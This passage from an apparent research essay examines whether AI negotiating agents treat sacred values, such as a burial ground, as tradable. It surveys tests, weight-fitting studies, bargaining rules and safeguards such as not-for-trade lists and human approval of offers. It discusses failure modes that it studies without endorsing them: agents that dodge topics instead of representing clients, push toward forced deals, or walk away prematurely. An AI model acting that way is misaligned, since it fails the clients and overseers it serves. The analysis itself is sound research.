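The researcher can shrink the harm instead of continuing to raise the offer. Suppose the ground holds 200 graves and the company wants to move only one. If the agent values each grave separately and equally, its halfway price drops from $90 million to $450,000, and it should accept $1 million about 83% of the time. If it refuses $1 billion for a single grave, the weights for the whole ground would have to total more than $200 billion, and a rule becomes the simpler explanation. A modeller could still explain the refusal by putting one large weight on leaving the ground completely untouched,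 since moving one grave would then lose as many points as moving all of them.

Shrinking the harm can also uncover a rule with a threshold. In Chang's example, no amount of chocolate could outrank the use of one's limbs above a certain level, perhaps the use of a big toe, but a very large amount might outrank something below that level. An agent might similarly refuse every offer to move fifty graves but accept money to move one. If a sweep only included offers for the whole ground, this agent would refuse them all, just like an agent that would never sell a single grave.

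Two further versions of the brief guard against false conclusions. In one, the community wants to move its graves because the river is flooding them. An agent that still refuses to help is probably avoiding the topic of graves rather than representing its client. In the other, the community says it would sell for the right price, so the curve should rise, and a flat curve would mean the agent is failing to do its job.

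The test also works when the agent represents the company. The community states that no payment could be enough, and the researcher records what the agent proposes next. If the agent raises its bid, it has treated the refusal as a step in haggling. If it proposes moving the shaft or asks what the community could accept, it has at least considered that money is not the obstacle. When the agent raises its bid, the researcher should also compare the result with the forest case, because an agent that does so after every refusal may have a fixed bargaining habit unrelated to the value.

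### Adding a small improvement

The price sweep tests for an exchange rate between a sacred value and money. A conflict between two sacred values needs a different test, because an agent that appears torn may have given both options the same score. This test comes from the small-improvement argument. Chang gave the argument its name, and in *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) uses it to defend the idea that options can be on a par.

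The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the argument with Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. Suppose that they are therefore exactly equal. A slightly improved legal career, say with a little more pay, is better than the original legal career. If the original was equal to the musical career, the improved one must be better than the musical career. Yet the person may well remain torn, and it would be odd if a small rise settled the question of how to live. The general form is:

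1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good either.

All four lines must concern the same question, such as which career would be better for this person overall. Critics reply that one career may be better without the person knowing it, or that "better" is too vague for the third line to be definitely true. Those who accept the argument disagree about whether A and B are on a par or cannot be compared at all. Researchers can use the test without settling this, because none of these possibilities can arise for an agent with exact scores: if A and B have the same total, one extra point for A must break the tie.

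To turn the argument into a test, the researcher needs two plans that the community describes as equally painful. Plan A spares the burial ground but drains a sacred spring, and plan B spares the spring but moves the graves. The researcher looks for a version of this choice in which the agent recommends each plan about half the time, whichever plan comes first. Plan A+ is the same as plan A, except that the company also repairs the wall around the burial ground. The agent should recommend A+ over A almost every time, which would confirm that it counts the repair as an improvement. The researcher then asks the agent to choose between A+ and B.

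The researcher should also try larger improvements, because a small one can fail to settle a choice for several reasons. The next table shows how often four imaginary agents would choose the improved plan over plan B, assuming that an agent picks at random between options it considers on a par.

| Improvement to plan A | Exact weights | Noisy weights | On a par | One of two fixed rules, at random |
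|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Small | 100% | 54% | 50% | 50% |
| Large | 100% | 84% | 100% | 50% |

For the noisy agent, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1, and the improvements are worth 0.1 and 1. The agent in the last column puts the graves first in half of its conversations and the spring first in the other half. It ignores the wall in both cases, so it looks torn even though it follows one rigid rule in each conversation.

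The noisy agent is the hardest to distinguish from one that considers the plans on a par, because 54% is so close to 50%. A researcher would need about 1,200 ordinary yes-or-no answers for a good chance of detecting the difference. Reading the probabilities of a model's first token would be quicker because, as Wasson and colleagues note, an identical prompt returns identical values. But if rewording the prompt shifts the probability by 10 points, a 4-point difference does little to distinguish the two agents.

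A model that always chose the first plan listed would produce 50% in every row once the researcher pooled both orders. It would look like the rule-follower in the last column and, when one plan was only slightly improved, like an agent facing options on a par. The order test therefore has to come first. The researcher should also avoid Raz's careers and other published examples, since a model may have learned the expected response from philosophy texts.

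The probe also can't always distinguish a strict ranking from exact weights. An agent with a strict ranking might treat the two plans as tied on every important value and use the wall as a tie-breaker. It would then choose A+ every time, as an agent with exact weights would, so the researcher still needs the price sweep.

### Fitting weights to competing aims

Researchers can also estimate weights directly by assuming a formula for how a speaker chooses what to say and finding the numbers that best fit a model's answers. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this for polite speech, where honesty often conflicts with kindness.

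In one of their scenarios, somebody bakes a cake and asks an experienced baker how it tasted. The model is given the baker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and picks one of eight replies, such as "not amazing". The researchers shuffled the replies for every question. They separately asked the model which descriptions were true of a cake with each rating, to account for how it understood the words.

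They then fitted a formula that psychologists had developed for people:

U = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression

Information measures how well the reply lets a listener work out the true rating. Kindness is the rating the listener would infer, since a higher rating is nicer to hear. Impression measures how well the reply makes the speaker appear to have the balance of honesty and kindness they want to project. The probability of each reply is proportional to exp(αU), so a higher α makes the speaker choose the reply with the highest U more reliably.

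In an invented example, a speaker chooses between calling a one-star cake "terrible" and "not amazing", with impression ignored and α set at 4. "Terrible" scores −0.2 for information and 1.2 for kindness, while "not amazing" scores −1.2 and 2.2. With weights of 0.7 on information and 0.3 on kindness, the totals are 0.22 and −0.18, and the speaker says "terrible" about 83% of the time. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the totals are 0.64 and 0.84, and the speaker says "terrible" about 31% of the time. Fitting estimates the weights from such percentages.

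Murthy and colleagues applied this to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Telling a model to be informative raised its estimated weight on information, while telling it to make people feel good lowered that weight and raised the weight on impression. These changes were larger than those in people given similar goals. By default, models that used a small amount of reasoning scored 0.228 higher than models that used none, on a scale from 0 (projecting only kindness) to 1 (projecting only honesty). The models without reasoning were different or earlier ones, for example GPT-4o rather than o4-mini, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

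They also trained two smaller models in eight ways and tracked the weights during training. Most of the change came in the first quarter. The choice of starting model seemed to affect the final weights more than the feedback data or the training method did.

The formula assumes that these models weigh honesty against kindness, so the fitted weights don't show that they do. Fitting it produces three weights for any set of answers. A model with the rule "never use a harsh word, and otherwise be as accurate as possible" would call the one-star cake "not amazing" every time, and the fit would assign it a heavy weight on kindness or impression.

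Murthy and colleagues' fitted weights predicted answers kept out of the fitting with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for the same formula with randomly chosen values. Testing whether the model weighs anything would require comparing this formula with a rival, such as a rule that excludes harsh words and then maximises accuracy. If the rule predicted the held-back answers better, that would be evidence against weights. If both did equally well, the test could not distinguish between them.

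The researchers also averaged each model's replies across stories and names before fitting. Wasson and colleagues warn that pooling can create an order that doesn't appear in any separate set of answers. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the three aims come from studies of people and may not best describe a language model.

A stronger test would use the weights to make a prediction that could fail. In the cake example, the researcher could add that the baker's friend is about to stake her savings on a bakery. Accuracy now matters more, so a model that weighs should eventually say "terrible", while the rule-follower never will. For a negotiating agent, the aims might be money, the graves and good relations with the company. If the fit implied that the agent would sell the ground for $90 million, the researcher could offer $200 million in a new negotiation and check whether the agent sells.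 Murthy and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about feedback, so this would be a new use of their method.

### Following a value through the transcript

The tests so far depend on choices that a researcher sets up. Transcript coding instead uses the record of what the parties said and signed in a real negotiation to trace what happens to a value from when somebody raises it to the final agreement.

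1. Before the talks, each party writes down which of its concerns it would exchange and which it would not. The coders need this because the topic alone does not reveal what a party holds sacred.
2. Two or more people read each transcript without knowing which model produced it. They mark every turn in which a value comes up, and whether the speaker presents it as a limit, a reason or an amount.
3. For each value, they record what the final agreement does with it. The agreement may keep it whole, keep part of it, exchange it for something else or leave it out.
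4. The researcher repeats the negotiation many times with the same brief and compares the results.

Suppose the community's agent says in its second turn that nobody may dig up the dead, but the agreement has the company move the graves at its own expense and pay $5 million into a heritage fund. The coders would mark the value as a limit in the second turn and as exchanged in the agreement. If this happened often, and more often as the fund grew, it would be good evidence of reduction to weights. If the agent were following a fixed rule, every agreement would keep the limit intact, or the talks would end without one. If identical briefs led to a ban in one run and a sale in the next, regardless of what the company offered, the result would be closer to noise.

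Coders who check only whether an agreement mentions a value can misjudge what the agreement allows. An agreement to "honour the ancestors" may still let a mining company dig up their graves. Another may not mention the graves because the company moved its shaft early in the talks and nobody needed to raise them again. A payment connected to a value isn't always a price for it, either. West Germany's reparations to Israel followed a public acknowledgement of guilt, and a coder who saw only the payment would misread them. A party may also give up a demand because it learned something, such as that the graves were empty.

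Because coding involves judgement, the researcher should report how far the coders agree beyond chance. For two coders, a common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders judge whether each of 100 values was kept or lost. They agree on 80, and each coder marks 70 as kept. By chance alone, they would agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which indicates weaker agreement than the 80% suggests.

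Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also handles more than two coders and missing answers. An alpha of 0 is the level expected by chance, and negative values mean more disagreement than chance. MINT Lab reports alpha for models that judged everyday dilemmas from Reddit. For repeated answers from the same model, it was 0.89 for one Claude model and 0.37 for Llama 2. Between different models, it ranged from −0.64 to 0.34.

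A language model did part of this kind of coding for the debates about blame, labelling the values in each explanation but not tracing them into the terms of a deal. People should do at least part of the coding here, because Kilov and colleagues found that some models had trouble picking out morally important details.

When coders often disagree, their instructions often need rewriting, but sometimes the negotiated deal itself is unclear. If a coder from the village and a coder from the mining industry disagree about whether a clause allows digging, the two parties will probably disagree about it too.

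## Is adding up values a mistake, and what could a negotiator do instead?

Suppose a price sweep shows that an agent sells the burial ground whenever the payment is high enough. Its designers still have to decide whether this is a fault. Some economists would call it a virtue, because everybody makes such trade-offs and the agent makes them openly.

### The case for numbers

Money, time and attention are limited, so a community that protects one thing has less left to protect others. Suppose a village council spends $200,000 to save one grave from a flooding river, and in the same year declines to spend $50,000 on a wall that would save another grave from a landslide. Nobody on the council has put a price on a grave. But if other graves face the same danger from landslides, the $200,000 would have paid for four walls and saved four graves. The council would have noticed this mistake if it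 had written down how much weight it gave to saving a grave.

An agent without a score sheet will still favour some values over others, and it may in effect be giving them weights that its client can't see or object to. If a score sheet gives the burial ground 60 points, somebody can say that 60 is absurd. When the agent is told only to "give due regard to heritage", the weight depends on what the model learned in training. This argument assumes that the model has consistent weights, but some models' choices are too inconsistent for that.

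Lexical priority, the main alternative to weighing, also has a problem. If graves come first, money counts only when two plans pose exactly the same risk to the graves. Almost every decision changes that risk slightly, since even a bus route past the cemetery adds vibration. The community would have to move the bus route, however many children it served, and lower values would almost never affect a decision.

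The community could avoid this with a threshold, such as ignoring any project with less than a 1% chance of disturbing a grave. But the threshold is itself a number, and small risks accumulate. If 100 separate projects each carry a 0.9% risk, the chance that at least one disturbs a grave is 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 60%.

### Goods that exclude a price

Joseph Raz's account of companionship suggests a reply, because it treats the refusal to compare as part of the relationship. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson extends this idea beyond personal relationships, arguing that people value things in different ways, not only in different amounts. They love a child, respect a stranger, admire a painting and use a hammer. A price suits things that people use. Asking what a burial ground is worth in dollars treats it as something to use, so even an enormous figure would misrepresent how the community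 values it.

This partly answers the argument from scarcity. The council's refusal to build a $50,000 wall shows a limit on what it will spend on protection, but doesn't show that it would accept $50,000 to let somebody dig up the grave. Similarly, parents who skip an expensive medical test for their child haven't shown that they would sell the child for the price of the test. A negotiator therefore can't safely treat a weight inferred from what people spend to protect something as the price they would accept to give it up.

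Defenders of numbers can accept all this and still object that Raz and Anderson, who explain why money is the wrong thing to offer, give less help when two goods of this kind conflict. If sparing the graves would drain a sacred spring, whoever decides must treat one of them as more important on this occasion. Many people also take jobs that keep them away from their spouses for a month at a time, partly for the pay. The offer from Raz's stranger would insult them, yet they do give up companionship for money when the exchange is described as a job. A pluralist can reply that people can choose between goods without measuring them. Someone can choose the graves without believing that they outweigh the spring by any particular amount, and can regret the loss of the spring afterwards.

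Which side is more convincing depends on whom the decision-maker answers to. A public body that divides a health budget answers to every patient, and explicit weights help people check its choices. The community's agent answers to a client that has already said what it will not sell. If the agent converts that instruction into a very large number, it replaces the client's judgement with its own, even if the economists are right about scarcity. Adding up points remains a good method for lorries, jobs and delivery dates.

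### Adding gains or multiplying them

Where numbers are acceptable, there is more than one way to combine them. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared two rules for choosing a compromise among groups. One adds up the groups' gains, and the other, called the Nash product, multiplies them:

Sum = Σ bₐuₐ

Nash product = Π uₐ^bₐ

Here uₐ is the gain to group a, and bₐ is the group's size or voting power. Each rule picks the proposal with the highest result. In one example, three groups consider proposals that would reduce the average cost of a medical visit. The table leaves out the groups' sizes because they are equal.

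| Proposal | Gains in dollars | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51, 1, 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1, 101, 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51, 51, 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Choosing by sum favors the second proposal, which saves the most money but leaves the first group with one dollar. Choosing by product favors the third, because one small factor lowers the whole product.

Multiplying gains is still a form of adding because, as Moore and colleagues point out, the proposal with the highest product also has the highest sum of logarithms. Logarithms grow more slowly as the gain increases, so a rise in a group's gain from 1 to 51 adds 3.93 to the score, while a rise from 51 to 101 adds only 0.68. But a large enough gain for some groups can still make up for a poor result for others. If the second proposal saved the two favoured groups $400 each, its product would be 160,000 and it would win.

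Moore and colleagues asked American online workers to choose the "best compromise" from sets of three proposals. The proposals affected the cost of visits, waiting times, travel times or years of life. Participants first had to pass a qualification test, which 646 of 3,239 people did. One group then saw a chart in which the largest area marked the highest sum, a second saw a chart in which the largest volume marked the highest product, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

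When the two rules disagreed, participants with charts chose the product's proposal in 145 to 165 of 216 responses, depending on the chart. Without charts, participants chose it in 116. The sum's proposal got 24 to 38 responses in every condition. Participants favoured the product even when their chart illustrated the sum. They also preferred it to a rule based only on the worst-off group.

A preference for equal shares could explain much of this. The researchers also tested a formula that adds up the gains and subtracts a penalty for inequality. Where the two formulas disagreed, people preferred the product. But with a penalty weight of 0.2 or 0.3, on a scale from 0 (no penalty) to 1 (only the penalty), the formulas never disagreed in the scenarios tested. Adding up the gains and subtracting a modest penalty would therefore explain the choices just as well. The word "compromise" may also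 have steered people towards the even split.

Adding gains and multiplying them often give the same answer. When Moore and colleagues generated scenarios with gains of 1, 51 or 101, the two rules gave different answers in 162 of 19,657 scenarios. When gains could be any whole number from 1 to 101, they gave different answers in about 17%.

The researchers gave the same scenarios to language models, with written descriptions in place of charts. The best model they tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so these results are dated. When the two rules favoured different proposals, GPT-4 chose the product's in 60 to 67 of 72 responses and never chose the sum's, which counts against the idea that it just added up everyone's gains. But when both rules favoured the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it in only 16 to 26 of 40 responses, while people with charts did so in 85 to 100 of 132. GPT-4 chose the shared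 proposal more often in scenarios with more varied gains. It could usually find the largest sum or product when asked directly, so bad arithmetic does not explain the misses. The researchers also told it that several parties might have to accept slightly worse outcomes to balance the group's desires, which may have favoured the product.

Both rules need a number for every party's gain. The product also needs a disagreement point, which is what each party would get without a deal. Suppose every group in the example would get $50 less without a deal than first assumed, so that every gain rises by 50. The second proposal becomes (51, 151, 151), with a product of 1,162,851, and the third becomes (101, 101, 101), with a product of 1,030,301. The lopsided proposal now has the higher product, although neither proposal has changed.

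In the dispute over the mine, the parties would also argue about that baseline. The community might choose the village as it was before any digging, while the company might choose a village where a court has already allowed digging. A negotiator couldn't score the deal under either rule if the community accepted no amount as a measure of losing its graves.

### When the parties disagree about facts

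In the health scenarios, everyone knew what each proposal would do. But the company and the community also disagree about what each proposal would do to the wells. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied how a machine should act for two parties with different beliefs. He looked for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs.

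The obvious design gives each party a fixed weight and maximises the weighted sum of their expected utilities. Critch proved that this is generally not Pareto-optimal when beliefs differ. The machine has to judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs. It also has to shift the weights according to how well each party predicted what the machine observes:

new weight of party i ∝ wᵢ × Pᵢ(observation)

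In his example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They start with weights of 0.5 each, and the cake looks red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing both by their total of 0.5 gives new weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, sharing it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3, so the robot gives it all to Alice.

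Both of them would have agreed to the bet in advance, because each expected to win. Each believed they had a 90% chance of getting the whole cake. That chance is worth 27 on average, while an equal split is worth 20. A robot with fixed equal weights would always split the cake. Any other fixed weights would also give at least one of them a lower expected value than the bet.

The loser of such a bet loses influence over the machine's later decisions, which could be disastrous for the community. Suppose the company thinks a water test has an 80% chance of coming back clean, and the community thinks it has a 30% chance. If the test is clean, each side's starting weight of 0.5 is multiplied by the probability it gave that result. The company then has 0.40 and the community 0.15, or about 0.73 and 0.27 after rescaling. Suppose also that sparing the graves is worth 60 to the community and digging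 them up is worth 40 to the company. At equal weights, the machine would spare the graves, by 30 to 20. After the clean test, which has no bearing on the graves, it would dig them up, by 29 to 16.

Critch's theorem does not require the community to accept this policy, because always sparing the graves is also Pareto-optimal in the example if the community starts with two-thirds of the weight. The parties must choose the starting weights themselves, and a policy that serves one party and ignores the other can satisfy the theorem's condition. The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch acknowledges that they might gain by misreporting what they want or believe. He proves the theorem but did not test the method with people or language models.

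A negotiator can keep the useful part by making the bet separately, for example through a promise of compensation if the wells go bad. Whether the wells go bad then settles the factual dispute without affecting the graves, and a party that exaggerated its confidence in the wells has to pay if they do.

### What could everyone accept?

Contractualism is a family of moral theories that judge an action by whether the people it affects could agree to it, or to the principles behind it. It seems well suited to negotiators, but some researchers who apply it to AI still compare values on a common scale.

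Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from the resources needed to find such an agreement. An ideal negotiation would include everyone affected, with full information and unlimited time. They propose that an AI system choose among less demanding substitutes, such as following an established rule or simulating what the parties would agree to. It could also bring real people together, which they consider particularly important in new situations with many parties. The system should pick the method with the best expected result after accounting for the resources it uses.

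When Levine and colleagues formalise this, they return to numbers by measuring the result with the Nash product. A footnote allows for alternatives, including views like Anderson's that reject putting numbers on well-being, but the paper doesn't develop any of them.

Their experiment tested prompts for moral judgement, not negotiation. DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini judged 240 dilemmas in which an AI agent could break a rule. Half were easy cases, where breaking the rule would do a lot of harm for a small benefit to one person, and half were hard cases, where it would do little harm and benefit everyone. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the most. Models told to choose the more efficient method for each case were in between on both accuracy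 and length.

These scores depend heavily on how the researchers defined a right answer. They set the answers themselves, using mutual benefit as the standard, and counted breaking the rule as correct in every hard case. The bargaining prompt gave the models the same standard and told them to ignore prior assumptions about rights and virtue. Near-perfect accuracy therefore shows that the models can apply this standard, but doesn't show whether it is a good one.

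The cases the researchers used to develop their prompts come close to a taboo trade-off. In one, a stranger offers Hank a million dollars to replace a single flower in his absent neighbour's flowerbed with a plastic one. The correct answer is that Hank may do it, since the neighbour would presumably agree in return for a share. Most people would probably accept this reasoning about a flower, but an agent that applied it to a single grave would be assuming consent that the community refuses to give.

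Actual consent is more reliable than presumed consent. Levine and colleagues also describe a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. If every neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, a system that takes the rule's purpose into account can allow an exception. The parties to a negotiation are usually available, so an agent should ask what they would accept rather than guess.

Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, get closer to doing without sums. They follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an action is permissible if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would allow it. Each objection has to come from an individual, on grounds that anybody in the same position could raise. Ten mild objections therefore do not add up to a strong one. The method works in four steps:

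1. Each person has a rating for how strongly the action affects each of their values. Ratings below that person's threshold drop out.
2. Facts determine who can raise which objection. Somebody can object to the disclosure of their own secret on grounds of privacy, for example, but their consent would cancel the objection.
3. Each remaining reason becomes an argument for or against the action.
4. When two arguments conflict, the one with the higher rating defeats the other.

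In the paper's example, a household assistant knows that somebody has secretly smoked a cigarette and has to decide whether to tell another person in the home, perhaps the smoker's partner. The smoker's privacy is rated 3, and the partner's autonomy, which more information would support, is rated 2, so the assistant keeps the secret. If ten relatives had the same claim to know, additive scoring would favour telling them by 20 to 3, but this method would still favour privacy. If privacy and autonomy were both rated 2, each argument would defeat the other and the method would recommend neither course.

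Marcos-Vidal and colleagues use only the order of the ratings and don't add them, but comparing the smoker's 3 with the partner's 2 still requires a common scale. In practice, they expect designers to assign the ratings or infer them from context, and they warn that parties could manipulate them. If the community rated its burial ground at 5, the company could rate its mine at 6. The method also shares a weakness with lexical priority, because one person's claim at 3 would defeat a million people's claims at 2.

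The paper works through only the household case, and the researchers did not test the method on people or models. The method also gives a single verdict, without letting the parties answer each other and revise their positions. It might help an agent decide whether an offer is defensible, but it can't yet carry out a negotiation.

### Recording why a value matters

A rating of 5 for the burial ground does not show what the community cares about. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object similarly to utility functions and preference orderings in general, because these mix values with impulses, fads and social pressure. Someone who puts a career ahead of relationships has the same ranking whether they are ambitious or giving in to other people's expectations. A ranking also can't record that a person values honesty because it makes trust possible.

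Developers now often write values as plain text and let a language model interpret them. Edelman and colleagues consider this too loose because the text doesn't define what counts as a value. They propose "thick models of value", structured representations that should separate lasting values from passing wants, represent shared norms as well as individual wishes, and include enough of the reasons behind a value to guide decisions in new situations.

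The reasons behind a ranking could matter a lot to a negotiator. Suppose two communities both rank an untouched burial ground above any payment. The first believes that the dead must stay where their families laid them, while the second objects to outsiders handling the remains. If a river began to flood both grounds and a company offered to pay each community's elders to move the graves, the first community might be offended and the second might welcome the offer. An agent that knew only their original rankings, which were identical, could not tell the two communities apart.

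Reasons could also support a value-based commitment, in which a party promises to protect a value as well as carry out particular terms. Suppose the company agrees not to dig within 100 metres of the graves, and later wants to run a conveyor belt over them, which the terms allow. If the company had also promised to leave the dead in peace, and the community had explained what would disturb them, the parties would have some basis for judging a case nobody foresaw. Such a promise may also give them more to argue about, so it would work better alongside precise terms than in place of them.

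Somebody still has to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues say they don't want to impose any one vision of a good life, but they want their models to identify what most people would recognise as legitimate values. A minority's taboo may look strange to most people, so a negotiator built on that test could treat it as a taste rather than a value. Even a full record of reasons would not settle which to save when a community can't save both its graves and its spring.

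There is little evidence for the approach. Edelman and colleagues list negotiation as one of five areas where they think it could help, and they write that people already use thick models in AI alignment and the design of institutions. But in their comparison of approaches, they describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

### Limits on what the agent may do

A firm that deploys a negotiator before these theories mature can still restrict the agent, starting by not assigning points to anything the client refuses to trade. The brief would list the burial ground as not for trade, and a separate program would check each message against the list before the agent sent it. The program should block enquiries about price as well as sales, because an offer can cause outrage even if nobody accepts it. The company's agent needs the list too, so that it stops bidding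 once the community has refused.

This check can miss an issue that is worded differently in the text. A simple program would not notice that "relocating heritage assets" means digging up graves, so the parties should use fixed terms for anything on the list. Clients may also overuse the check. If each side marks ten issues, there may be nothing left to negotiate, and a client who is bluffing can veto a proposal without giving anything up. Asking clients to give a reason for each entry might discourage some of this.

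The utility of minus infinity in PieArena is a mathematical version of the same safeguard. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model respects a not-for-trade list throughout a long negotiation, though researchers could adapt a price sweep to do so.

A person could also approve any proposal that affects a listed issue, in keeping with the concern for human autonomy in the title of Chen's thesis. The approval has to come before the other side sees the proposal, because approving only the final contract would be too late if an earlier message contained the insult. But a person who had to approve 200 messages a day would soon stop reading them. Limiting approvals to listed issues would help, as would showing the exact clause beside the client's own words instead of relying on the agent's summary. Nobody approved the agents' offers in the large negotiation tests, so those tests don't measure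 how often an approver would catch a bad clause.

The agent must also be allowed to end without a deal, an outcome that Anantaprayoon and colleagues' training never rewarded. An agent that maximises the sum or the Nash product faces similar pressure to agree, because both rank any deal in which everyone gains above no deal. It will report an impasse only if its score sheet contains no such deal.

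A report of an impasse can still be useful. The agents might agree on when lorries can run and who will test the wells, and record that the company's plan requires digging where the community forbids it. The village council and the company's directors, or a human mediator, would then know what remains in dispute.

Models may not use this exit even when they have it, as they seldom used the coin flip in the kidney dilemmas. The models that reliably walked away in PieArena had scores to guide them, and a refusal expressed only in words may be harder to recognise. Researchers could test this by mixing negotiations that have an acceptable deal with others that have none, and counting both forced agreements and premature impasses. Both counts are needed because an agent that gave up whenever somebody sounded offended would score best on forced agreements alone.
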